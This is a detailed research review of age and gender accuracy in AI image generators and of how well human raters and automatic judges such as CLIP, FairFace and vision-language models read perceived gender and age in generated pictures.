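Image generators have improved a lot since these tests. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 generators from 1 to 10 on how well their pictures matched the prompts. GPT Image 1 scored 5.48, while its successor GPT Image 2 scored 8.96 and Google's Nano Banana 2.0 scored 8.76. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, on much harder tasks.

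These overall scores don't measure age accuracy separately. A generator that follows long, complicated instructions probably also follows "60-year-old" more closely, so the errors above may overstate those of the best current models. But an image can match everything else in a prompt and still show someone who looks 50 instead of 60.

In *GenOlympiad*, GPT-Image-2.5's score under strict marking rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. A rewriter could also turn "a 60-year-old man" into a description of his hair, skin and posture. A simple experiment could test whether this makes his age more accurate, since the description might instead make him look too old.

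### Younger women, older men

If a prompt doesn't mention age, a face of any apparent age satisfies it. A textbook publisher who asks for a woman doctor and a man doctor may still get a young woman and a middle-aged man.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the apparent ages of the men and women in their pairs of pictures, which started from the same random noise and differed only in the word "man" or "woman". Across the same 20 jobs and four generators as before, the women looked younger on average in 79 of the 80 combinations. The average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 in PixArt-Σ. PixArt-Σ's female janitors looked 23.7 years younger than its male ones, and its female teachers 18 years younger.

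A single classifier estimated all of these ages by assigning a probability to each of nine age ranges and averaging the ranges, weighted by those probabilities. Nobody checked the estimates by hand. If the classifier tends to underestimate women's ages, it would do so in all 80 combinations, so the near-unanimous result is weaker evidence than it looks. However, a constant bias can't explain why the gap is five times as large in one generator as in another, or why it reaches 23.7 years in a single job.

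In the other three generators, the age gap was wider in better-paid jobs, so women drawn as lawyers, doctors and executives looked especially young next to the men. The rank correlations between pay and the age difference were −0.51 to −0.65. These are rough estimates because they are based on only 20 jobs, and a measured correlation of −0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to −0.8. PixArt-Σ showed almost no correlation (0.02), and its largest gap was in a low-paid job.

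The job can't be the only reason the women looked younger, because they also looked younger in plain portraits that named no job. Posture, by contrast, differed between men and women only when the prompt named a job.

Age also seems to take shape later in generation than gender. Chakraborty and colleagues' method of averaging the two genders in the first steps removed 79 to 97% of the overall difference in pose, activity and objects, but only 29 to 40% of the age gap. That makes sense if apparent age depends largely on skin texture and other fine detail, which diffusion models add towards the end.

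Generators may have learned the age gap between women and men from photographs on the web. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed 657,035 Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "banker". People labelled the gender and age of each face. The women looked younger than the men, even when the search specified the gender ("female doctor").

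For celebrities, Guilbeault and colleagues calculated true ages from public biographies and dated photographs. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on the film database IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. So, at least in these collections, the gap can't be explained by viewers misjudging ages.

The photographs also don't match the workforce. According to the US census, working women and men don't differ systematically in age. In sales, production and service jobs, the women were older than the men in every census year examined, yet Google Images showed the men as older.

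In online images, too, the men were more likely to look older than the women in better-paid jobs, but the correlation was much weaker, at 0.11. The jobs differ too much to compare this result directly with the one for the generators. Chakraborty and colleagues selected 20 jobs, while Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 categories to the census.

The association between gender and age also appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more it was associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87). According to a Nature Asia press release about the study (2025), ChatGPT wrote 40,000 résumés for 54 jobs and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. Make-up and photo filters therefore can't be the whole explanation. An image generator could learn the association from photographs, captions or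 both, although neither study traced it through a generator's training data.

Such pictures can influence the people who see them. In an experiment with 459 participants, Guilbeault and colleagues found that searching Google for images of jobs strengthened age-related gender bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. They didn't test generated pictures, but there is no obvious reason those would have less effect.

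### Anger adds twenty years

Prompt words unrelated to age can also change how old a generated face looks. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues used eight generators to make 56,000 faces, with each generator producing 1,000 for a neutral prompt and 1,000 for each of six emotions. They then used the face classifier FairFace to sort the faces into age groups.

With the neutral prompt, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces in six of the eight generators. In SANA, over 60% were white girls aged 10 to 19. (The commercial GPT-Image-1 also has a strong default age. In *KG-FairDiff* (2026), a study of prompt rewriting, the people it drew were more skewed by age than by gender or race.)

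When the prompt asked for an angry person, the average share of people aged 20 to 39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, and the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. Disgust had a similar but smaller effect. Both emotions also increased the share of men. Happiness changed the mix of people least.

The FairFace classifier might mistake a furrowed brow for a sign of middle age, which would produce the same result even if the ages of the people in the images hadn't changed. To check for this, Wei and colleagues tested the classifier on 4,000 faces per emotion. It rarely confused young, middle-aged and old people, whatever the emotion, so most of the shift in age is probably real.

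The study's main check of FairFace also tests the generators. It compared FairFace's answers with prompts for people of each gender, race and age group, which used words such as "teenager", "middle-aged" and "old". Most disagreements were between neighbouring age groups, and agreement was comparatively high for people over 60. This would hardly be possible if the generators had ignored the age words. So generators that rarely draw an old person by default can draw one on request, just as they mostly follow a request for a man or a woman despite strong gender defaults.

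However, this test is much coarser than the one with exact ages, because most of the groups span 20 years.

### Missing and exaggerated wrinkles

A prompt can also describe a sign of age instead of giving a number. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, expected that generators would tend not to produce features that people consider unattractive, including wrinkles. They generated 5,984 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, an open model from Freepik. Sixty social media users, mostly women in their twenties and thirties, rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters for each.

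In the examples that Dinkar and colleagues show, the men generated directly from the prompt "A man with deep wrinkles" have no apparent wrinkles. But the ratings don't show a general pattern. Prompts with unflattering features matched their pictures about as well as prompts with flattering ones, and the unflattering prompts for women had some of the best matches. Dinkar and colleagues drew no definite conclusion about resistance to unflattering prompts.

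The raters also judged 74% of the people to be between 18 and 34. Most of the prompts described features such as eye colour or nose shape, so this is further evidence that the generators default to young people, but it doesn't show that they ignored requests for older people.

*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) describes examples of the opposite problem. Portraits of elderly people had exaggerated wrinkles and harsh, dramatic lighting. Children in the same set looked older than requested, including a girl who was supposed to be 11 but looked 14 to 16. The evidence is again a handful of pictures.

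These observations needn't conflict. The word "elderly" may produce a whole stereotype, with white hair and deeply lined skin, while "a man with deep wrinkles" starts from the default man, who is young. To test this, researchers could request the same ages with and without a description of the skin and have viewers estimate each face's age. The results could also help explain Epic Realism's error of almost eight years for people in their seventies, since smooth skin would make them look too young and exaggerated wrinkles too old.

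### Teaching a generator to age a face

Controlling age is hardest when the generator must also keep a particular person recognisable. Personalisation models such as InstantID, PuLID and InfiniteYou use a photograph and a prompt to generate a new picture of the same person. They tend to copy the person's age from the photograph along with the face.

In *AgeBooth*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used photographs of celebrities to generate images of the same people at 15, 45 and 75. The prompts stated the age and included words such as "boy" or "old man". MiVOLO, an age-estimation model, then estimated how old the people looked. In InstantID's images, they looked 22.3 years old on average for a requested age of 15, and also for 45. For a requested age of 75, they looked 38 on average, and almost all of them looked too young.

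AgeBooth adds age control in three steps:

1. It trains two small sets of extra weights for the generator, one on about 30 photographs of people aged 10 to 20 and the other on a similar number of people aged 70 to 80.
2. It blends the two sets. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the young set goes into the mix.
3. It blends the encoded prompts in the same proportion: $c = \alpha\,c_{\text{young}} + (1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{old}}$.

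A separate component supplies the person's identity. Choosing its strength involves a compromise, because a weak setting loses the likeness and a strong one added unwanted wrinkles and beards.

The table shows the mean absolute error in years, first without AgeBooth and then with it.

| Model | Target age 15 | Target age 45 | Target age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 7.35 → 4.92 | 22.66 → 16.90 | 37.17 → 24.14 |
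| PuLID | 9.13 → 2.82 | 4.43 → 4.32 | 24.66 → 3.98 |
| InfiniteYou | 11.38 → 4.17 | 16.52 → 12.11 | 30.77 → 23.18 |

With PuLID, AgeBooth cuts the error at 75 from almost 25 years to 4. With InstantID and InfiniteYou, people who should be 75 still look about 51. SAM, an older method that edits the age of a face within the original photograph, was off by only 6.44 years at 75, but Zhu and colleagues found that such editing often damages the likeness and leaves hair, face shape or clothing that don't suit the new age.

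InfiniteYou's errors also largely cancel when the requested age is 45. Without AgeBooth, the people it generated looked 41 on average, only four years too young. But the typical error was 16.5 years, so many must have looked far too young and others far too old.

Two of the three target ages, 15 and 75, fall within the age ranges of the training photographs, which probably makes them easier to match than an age in between. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that blending can make the age less accurate. The apparent age doesn't rise evenly as $\alpha$ changes, so they suggest fitting a curve to convert between the two. Fitting it would require reliable age estimates for the generated faces. If those estimates came from MiVOLO, any systematic error in them would carry over into the age control.

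## Whose reading of a face counts as correct?

A generated person has no real gender or age, so researchers must choose a standard before they can say that a judge misread either one. They can use the words of the prompt, one annotator's answer, the majority answer of a panel, or all of the panel's answers. The prompt works as the target for a generator, but a judge has to be compared with people's answers. A majority vote is usually enough for gender, because viewers agree on most faces. Viewers routinely differ by several years when they estimate age, so researchers need both the panel's average and its spread.

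### Ten viewers, two portraits

Suppose a generator makes one portrait for the prompt "a man" and another for "an 18-year-old woman". Of ten viewers, six see a woman in the first portrait, three see a man and one can't tell. The same viewers estimate the age of the woman in the second at 16, 17, 17, 18, 19, 19, 20, 21, 21 and 22.

| Standard | Androgynous portrait | Young face |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | man | 18 |
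| One annotator | woman, man or "can't tell" | anything from 16 to 22 |
| The panel's majority | woman | no majority for any age |
| The panel's full spread | 60% woman, 30% man, 10% can't tell | average 19, standard deviation 2 years, 30% under 18 |

If a judge labels the first portrait "woman", the label is wrong when scored against the prompt but right when scored against the majority of annotators. With only one annotator, the result depends on which person was chosen.

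A majority label also hides how close the vote was. A judge that answers "man" gets no credit, even though three viewers in ten agree with it. For exact ages there may be no majority (here 17, 19 and 21 have two votes each). Researchers can sort the estimates into bands, but wide bands hide disagreement too. If one band runs from 15 to 29, all ten estimates for the young woman fall inside it, although three of the viewers think she is a minor, which would matter to a company choosing a picture for a beer advertisement.

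A score can take the spread into account. ChaLearn, a contest in estimating apparent age from photographs, used a rule that *DAGER* (2017) describes:

$$\epsilon = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the judge's estimate, $\mu$ the average of the raters' estimates and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The error is 0 for an exact match and approaches 1 for a bad miss. For the young woman, a judge that answers 17 gets an error of 0.39. If the raters had agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 1 year, the same answer would get an error of 0.86. Adjusting for disagreement in this way is fair to the judge, but a low error on some group of faces might just mean that raters disagree about them, so it makes sense to report the error in years as well.

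### Why the prompt can't grade a judge

When the portrait is judged as the generator's output, most viewers count the androgynous face as an error only because the prompt was "a man". If the prompt had been "a woman", six of the ten viewers would have judged the same picture correct.

However, grading judges by how often they agree with the prompt can favour the wrong one. Suppose a generator receives 100 requests for a man and draws 95 men and 5 women. A judge that reads every picture correctly will agree with the prompt 95 times, while one that always answers "man" will agree 100 times. A team that chose its judge this way would pick the second one and report that the generator made no mistakes.

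Wei and colleagues checked FairFace against the gender and age words in their prompts. When FairFace's label disagreed with the prompt, either FairFace or the generator could have been wrong. High agreement is still informative, because the generator and FairFace would have to make matching mistakes to produce it by accident.

### How often people agree on gender

People rarely hesitate when labelling gender in clear portraits. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, generated 15,000 pictures of hospital staff with six openly available generators and labelled them all by eye. They report finding no androgynous figures and say most people had strongly marked male or female features. They replaced only 68 pictures, which showed either both a man and a woman or nobody. When a surgical mask and cap hid too much of the face, they voted on the label, and every vote was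 unanimous.

The wording of the prompts probably helped. In early tests, "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so Vandewiele and colleagues asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. The prompts didn't specify a gender, so the results show the generators' defaults. All 3,000 nurses were women. Men made up at least 92% of surgeons in five generators but 23% in FLUX.1. Their share in FLUX.1 ranged from 5% for a "beautiful" portrait to 67% for a "corporate" one.

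The unanimous votes on masked faces are weaker evidence than they seem, because the annotators could see the surgical clothing and may have shared an expectation about who wears it. People also tend to see a man when a picture gives few cues to gender. In *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, participants mostly judged adult figures without gender cues to be male, even though they could answer "I don't know". *Converging Evidence of Ubiquitous Male Bias in Human Sex Perception* describes the same tendency for faces and hands. A panel can therefore agree on a gender that the picture doesn't show. Hand labelling can also introduce simple mistakes. For one set of 100 paramedics, Vandewiele and colleagues list 94 men and 16 women, which adds up to 110.

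In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had three workers label each person in photographs from the web. The workers saw each person in a cropped image so that the surroundings wouldn't influence their answers. They labeled gender as man, woman or unsure, and age as one of five bands or unsure.

| | All three agreed | At least two agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
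| Gender | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.89 |
| Age band | 48.8% | 97.2% | 0.44 |

(Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce.)

Given these figures, relying on one annotator is risky. For gender, the vote was two to one for 7.1% of people. A third of the labels for those people, or about 2.4% of all labels, therefore went against the majority. For age, the same calculation gives 16%. Most wrong-gender rates measured with automatic judges lie between 0 and 6%, so a single annotator's deviations could be as large as the error researchers want to measure. Generated portraits are usually clearer than small crops from web photographs, though, so 2.4% is probably too high for them.

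Annotators' agreement on generated faces has varied with the pictures. Two annotators of *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of synthetic faces for research on pain, agreed on every gender and every age class. The three annotators of *A Friendly Face*, who labelled the output of 2022 generators, reached kappas of 0.75 to 0.92 for gender and 0.54 to 0.76 for age. Agreement on both was lowest for Stable Diffusion, whose pictures were the least realistic.

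The choice of raters could matter most for androgynous faces. *Beyond She and He*, a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, describes a study in which participants saw an androgynous face as rather feminine. Cisgender participants (those whose gender matches the one assigned at birth) used fewer gender-neutral pronouns than transgender and non-binary participants did. The rater's sex may matter less. In *Male or Female?*, participants rated how male or female faces looked, including blends of male and female faces, and women's and men's ratings didn't differ significantly.

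Researchers also have to decide what to do when annotators disagree. For *AI-Face* (2024), a large set of AI-generated faces, annotators kept the majority label and settled complete disagreements by discussion. Lian and colleagues generated new pictures until everyone agreed. Both methods produce clear labels but hide the difficult faces. *A Friendly Face* turned the answers into numbers and averaged them, which gives every annotator equal weight. But if "man" counts as +1, "woman" as −1 and "gender neutral" as 0, an average of 0 could mean that all three annotators saw an androgynous person or that each gave a different answer. Garcia and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the individual labels along with the majority label.

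### How far people disagree about age

*A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error that age studies often mix up. Bias is the difference between the average age viewers perceive and the person's real age. Spread is how far individual estimates lie from that average. Generated faces have no real age, so only spread has a direct equivalent for them.

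Ganel and colleagues analysed age estimates from two experiments, one with 30 students and 240 photographs, the other with 70 people online and about 140 different photographs. A single estimate differed from the panel's average by an average of 4.7 years in the first experiment and 5.4 in the second, and from the person's real age by 5.9 and 7.0 years. *Asymmetric contextual effects in age perception* gives a similar range of 6 to 8 years for recent research, compared with the 3 to 4 years that early studies claimed from small sets of faces. The uncertainty in one annotator's guess is therefore about as large as the generators' average errors of three to five years.

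In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained models to predict both how old a face looks and how much people disagree about it. They used 7,591 photographs with about 38 estimates each. The models predicted a standard deviation of about 4.2 years among raters. With that much disagreement, the standard error would be 1.3 years for the average of ten raters and 0.7 years for the average of 38. But Foitos and colleagues give a standard error of 0.3 years, which would require a standard deviation of about 1.8 years. The 4.2-year estimate fits better with what Ganel and colleagues found.

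Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they all share, and raters' culture can produce such a bias. In *Differences between perceived age and chronological age in women* (Voegeli, Schoop and colleagues, 2021), 600 people in China, France, India, Japan and South Africa made nearly 52,000 age estimates from photographs of 180 women without make-up. For women aged 20 to 34, the five countries' average estimates differed by up to about 7 years. The differences shrank to about 4 years for women aged 35 to 49 and 2 years for those aged 50 to 66. South African raters overestimated ages the most and French raters the least.

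This is a serious problem for faces near 18. A panel in one country might judge the young woman from the example to be 19, and a panel in another might put her in her mid-twenties. Individuals differ even more. In *Your ID, please?*, 68 observers estimated the ages of women aged 18 to 21, some of them wearing make-up or a face mask. Their average errors ranged from 2.3 years too young to 15 years too old. Only eight were accurate to within a year, and 53 guessed more than a year too old. Panels seem to do better with children. In *The Dartmouth Database of Children's Faces*, whose models were aged 6 to 16, the panel's average estimate was off by 1.36 years.

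A rater's own age seems to matter less than culture. Ganel and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found little support for many researchers' assumption that people are better at judging faces of their own age. Familiarity with one's own ethnic group isn't a reliable advantage either. In *Recognizing Age-Separated Face Images*, Indian raters chose the right age group for 56% of Caucasian faces but 31% of Indian ones.

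The bias in human estimates also raises a question about what a generator should aim for. According to Ganel and colleagues, viewers see young adults as about 4 years older than they are and old adults as about 5 years younger. Suppose a generator learned from photographs of real 70-year-olds and reproduces them perfectly. Viewers would place its faces at about 65, and the signed age error would be −5 years. Someone who wants a picture that readers will take for a 70-year-old has reason to call that an error, but someone who wants a realistic 70-year-old doesn't. Researchers could tell the two apart by mixing photographs of real people of known age into the same rating session. (Ganel and colleagues tested only white faces, so the size of the correction may differ for others.)

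### Can anyone read gender from a face?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask people or software for the gender of a face. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes disputes this for automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to people in photographs and videos. Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people* summarises the findings from 58 papers. Researchers treated gender as binary more than 90% of the time and as unchangeable more than 70% of the time. In research specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physical more than 80% of the time.

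The main objection to reading gender from a face is that gender is a matter of self-identification, so a photograph can't show it. Software that offers only "man" and "woman" always misclassifies non-binary people. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 finding by Scheuerman and colleagues that commercial services performed consistently worse on transgender people and couldn't classify non-binary genders. A wrong label does further harm if the software controls access to a building or raises an alert at an airport. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) adds that trans and gender non-conforming people experience involuntary classification as harmful in itself, and that using only two classes erases the genders of many indigenous and non-Western societies.

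The usual answer is that a test can measure only perceived gender. *VisoGender* (2023), a benchmark built from photographs, states that an outside annotator inferred its labels from features such as clothing and hair, and that the labels may differ from the person's identity. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), annotators chose between predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine and unknown, after being reminded that norms of gender expression vary across cultures.

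Scoring perceived gender is easier to defend for generated people than for photographs, because there is no real person whose identity could be mislabeled. But it can still do harm. A picture of a woman with a shaved head and a strong jaw gets a lower score if viewers take her for a man. If developers train a generator on that score, it will probably produce more women with long hair and make-up. Without any measurement, however, nobody could show that a generator draws women when users ask for men.

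### Prompts for non-binary people

The reply works much less well when the prompt asks for "a non-binary person". Perceived gender would offer three ways to score the picture:

- Only an androgynous person counts as correct. This turns a stereotype into a rule, since many non-binary people don't look androgynous.
- Any person counts as correct. Then no picture can be wrong, and the test measures nothing.
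- The annotators decide whether the person looks non-binary. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* left out this label because annotators can't see gender identity in a picture.

Girrbach and colleagues let an automatic judge, a vision-language model, label people in generated pictures "nonbinary". The option made almost no difference, because the judge chose it for only 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. The prompts didn't ask for non-binary people, so the count isn't an error rate. It also doesn't show whether the generators rarely drew such people or the judge rarely used the label.

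Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, found that three generators from 2022 often gave transgender women features that people regard as masculine. They stress that such a picture isn't wrong in itself, because some trans women do look like that. The problem is a generator that draws all of them that way. A test of perceived gender would mark each picture wrong for looking like a man, although the problem only shows up across many pictures.

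Ungless and colleagues had six annotators examine 984 pictures for realism, nudity, flags, symbols and text, without recording gender. Of the pictures generated for non-binary terms, 28% contained symbols or text, significantly more than for plain prompts such as "a woman". Of those for trans terms, 12% showed nudity, also significantly more. These questions reveal misrepresentation that a gender label would miss, but annotators can still disagree on the answers. They agreed perfectly on whether a picture contained a person, but much less on whether it contained a flag.

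The people concerned might not welcome a benchmark that leaves such prompts out. Ungless and colleagues surveyed 35 people who aren't cisgender and interviewed four of them. The respondents strongly disliked the idea of generators ignoring words for their identities, and the interviewees feared that such shortcuts would erase their community. They preferred better training data, although some worried about the safety of collecting it. Nearly all the respondents lived in Western countries and all had some familiarity with AI, so the survey may not represent others.

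### Counting differences without naming them

Another way to avoid gender classes is to ask how much a set of pictures varies. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. Raters see two sets of eight pictures of the same thing, such as apples, together with an attribute, such as colour. They count the different colours in each set, without a list to choose from, and then say which set is more diverse.

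Raters needed to know which attribute to judge. In a pilot with known answers, they were right 26.7% of the time when they judged diversity in general, 53.3% when they knew the attribute, and 77.9% when they also counted. Albuquerque and colleagues then compared five generators, and the raters agreed closely. The researchers tested only images of food, nature and everyday objects, but they suggest that future research could use the method to measure demographic diversity without classifying anyone.

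Asking raters to count the genders in a set of images could show whether a generator responds to "a nurse" with eight similar women. It couldn't measure a wrong-gender rate, because the count ignores the prompt. If the prompt is "a man", eight women and eight men both give a count of one. The count also reveals little about the size of a skew, since seven men and one woman give the same result as four of each. Raters still have to classify each person mentally, so the main benefit is that researchers don't have to fix the classes in advance.

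Age would be even harder to count because it has no natural categories. In the pilot, raters counted only three or four kinds of chair in a set that should have had eight, because materials such as iron and aluminium looked alike. They would probably also undercount the ages in a set of eight people aged 20 to 34, spaced two years apart.

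## How well do automatic judges read gender and age in generated images?

When a generated picture clearly shows one person, the most widely used automatic judges correctly identify 97 to 99% of men but only 77 to 90% of women. Newer vision-language models have scored 100% for gender on one test, but such models mostly guess "male" when a picture hides the person's gender. Age is harder to judge, and general-purpose models chose the right one of three wide age groups for 32 to 82% of generated people. The best specialised estimators are off by two to three years for young adults in real photographs, an error that matters most around age 18.

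### Women read as men

Lyu and colleagues compared seven gender judges on the same pictures. They combined the words "a photo of one real person" with 100 descriptions, including 40 professions and 30 personality traits, and none of the prompts named a gender. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each generated 20 pictures per prompt, 6,000 in total. Two annotators labelled every picture independently, with a kappa of 0.86, and then discussed their disagreements. About 3,810 pictures clearly showed a man and 1,441 a woman.

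| Judge | How it reaches an answer | Men read correctly | Women read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | compares the picture with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" | 97.45% | 90.15% |
| BLIP-2 | answers a question about whether the person looks male or female | 98.82% | 88.33% |
| FairFace | finds the face and classifies it | 98.69% | 88.26% |
| MiVOLO | finds the person, crops the picture and classifies the crop | 98.80% | 81.44% |
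| Face++ | finds the face and classifies it, as an online service | 98.12% | 77.06% |

Every judge misread women as men more often than the reverse. CLIP's error rate was about four times as high for women as for men, and MiVOLO's was about 15 times as high. FairFace and MiVOLO learned from photographs with gender labels, while CLIP and BLIP-2 learned mostly from captioned pictures, so a flaw in either training method alone can't explain the shared gap.

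Some of the gap may come from mistakes in the human labels. The set has 2.6 times as many men as women, so the same rate of labeling mistakes raises the measured error rate more for women than for men. If the annotators had marked 1% of the men as women, a flawless judge would seem to misread 2.6% of the women. Marking 1% of the women as men would add only 0.4 points to the error rate for men. Mistakes on that scale could make up a quarter of CLIP's errors on women, but they can't account for the 23% that Face++ got wrong.

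The scores also cover only the clear pictures that each judge labelled. Face++ returned nothing for Stable Diffusion 3, and BLIP-2's published percentages imply that it labelled about 69% of the men but only half of the women.

With CLIP, the choice of phrases can matter more than the choice of model. A variant called CLIP-Uncertain uses the same model with longer phrases, such as "A photo of a person who looks like a man", and adds a third option for people of uncertain gender. It got only 37.38% of the women it labelled right. The percentages imply that it labelled about 1,070 women and called about 670 of them men. Plain CLIP misread only about 142 women in the whole set, so the new phrases must have turned more than 500 correct readings into wrong ones. A study that uses CLIP as its judge should therefore publish the exact phrases it used.

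Lyu and colleagues also built their own judge, CLIP-Enhance. It rejects pictures without a clear face or with a prominent second person, crops the rest to the main person, and runs plain CLIP on them. Its accuracy was 98.95% for men and 92.38% for women. Cropping probably helped, although rejecting a few difficult pictures may account for part of the gain.

Other studies have reported very different accuracies for CLIP, so a judge's accuracy on one set of pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Lyu and colleagues cite one study that measured 65.83% on Adience, a collection of real photographs, and another in which CLIP agreed with people on 78 to 85% of generated pictures.

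### A perfect score on 1,000 pictures

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, including several open vision-language models, on 1,000 generated pictures. The pictures covered both sexes, four racial groups and the same three age groups as *BIGbench*, with boundaries at 30 and 60. Ten annotators from varied backgrounds labeled them.

| Judge | Sex correct | Age group correct |
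|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 32.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, fine-tuned on FairFace | 100% | 95.2% |

A judge that makes no errors on 1,000 pictures may still have an error rate above zero. If it misreads a share $p$ of all such pictures, the chance that it gets $n$ of them right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest error rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect score is

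$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 pictures, this is 0.3%. So the test supports an accuracy of at least 99.7%, which is enough to measure a generator that draws the wrong gender 2 or 3% of the time.

The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for smaller groups. Two sexes, four racial groups and three age groups make 24 combinations, with about 42 pictures each if the set is balanced. A judge could read all 42 pictures of elderly South Asian women correctly and still have a true error rate of up to 7% on such pictures.

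The result also applies only to pictures like the ones in the test. Each picture needed an agreed label, which may have excluded people whose sex was hard to determine. Three judges scored 100%, so the test is too easy to show which of them reads gender best. Luo and colleagues don't report results for men and women separately, so it isn't clear whether CLIP and BLIP-2 again made most of their errors on women.

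CLIP's overall accuracy was 87.2% here, much lower than the 95.45% in the comparison by Lyu and colleagues. The difference in the share of women explains only part of the drop, because CLIP's accuracies there would still average 93.8% with equal numbers of men and women.

MiniCPM-V-2 identified people's sex almost perfectly, but did no better at identifying their age group than random guessing among three equally common groups. Fine-tuning InternVL on 195,028 photographs from the FairFace collection raised its accuracy from 82.1% to 95.2%. Some of that gain may come from learning where each age group begins and ends. If the test labels count 35-year-olds as middle-aged, a model that starts that group at 40 will mislabel them even when it estimates their age correctly.

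Such wide groups also make an accuracy of 95.2% easier to reach. Luo and colleagues' test can't support their claim that the fine-tuned model surpasses human consensus in ambiguous cases, because it treated the annotators' labels as the correct answers.

They left out classifiers like FairFace, arguing that these can't tell the main person from people in the background. That objection hardly matters for single portraits, and FairFace also did well on Wan and Chang's pictures of two people.

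### Guessing when the picture gives no answer

Some generated pictures show a person from behind, in full protective gear or with a face too blurred to read. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) studied how four open vision-language models respond to such pictures: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL2.5. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate faceless or obscured figures in 15 jobs, usually 60 pictures per job, and a human annotator removed any pictures with visible signs of gender.

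When the prompt was "Describe what this person is doing", three of the four models almost never mentioned a gender. LLaVA sometimes did, and it described 80% of the delivery drivers as men. The second prompt, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", is close to the question that researchers put to BLIP-2. The models answered "male" for 76 to 88% of the figures, on average over the 15 jobs. In the United States, women make up an average of 58% of the workers in these jobs.

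| Job | Women in the US workforce | Figures guessed to be male, across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Make-up artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

Job stereotypes can't explain these guesses, because a judge relying on them would guess that most hairdressers and babysitters are women. In one example, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women" and then guessed that the florist was male.

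The only right answer for these pictures is "can't tell", so these guesses aren't strictly misreadings. But a judge that has to choose a gender will label most of these figures as men.

The models' internal calculations didn't always match their answers. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and transforms these vectors layer by layer before it produces any words. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the vectors with those for gendered words, such as "father" and "wife". For each patch, they found the $k = 20$ closest words and averaged their genders:

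$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is −1 for a male word and +1 for a female one. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest associations.

For firefighters and construction workers, the male association lasted to the final layer. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, a female association built up in the middle layers but collapsed towards the end, and most answers were "male". No job had a male association in the middle layers but mostly "female" answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers suppress female associations but not male ones.

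The evidence for this mechanism is good but incomplete. The scores depend on one way of comparing picture vectors with word vectors, and the researchers haven't tested how much another method would change them. The scores also correlate only moderately (0.52) with a separate classifier trained on pictures of visible men and women. However, changing the vectors directly changed the answers. Removing a gender direction from the middle layers made "female" answers less common, and adding a female direction could flip a "male" answer, while adding a comparable random vector didn't.

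The suppression seems to start before developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, since the version of Qwen2-VL without that training showed a milder form of it. It also seems to depend on processing a picture. When the models received only a job title as text, the female association for nurses and florists grew stronger towards the last layers. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses produced similar answers to generated ones, so the suppression doesn't seem to be specific to generated pictures.

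Clothing affected the associations too. Giving a construction worker a pink hat cut the male association by about half, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female association for nurses compared with blue scrubs. These changes were in internal scores, not in answers, but they suggest that an automatic judge might misread the gender of a man in a pink shirt when his face is hard to see.

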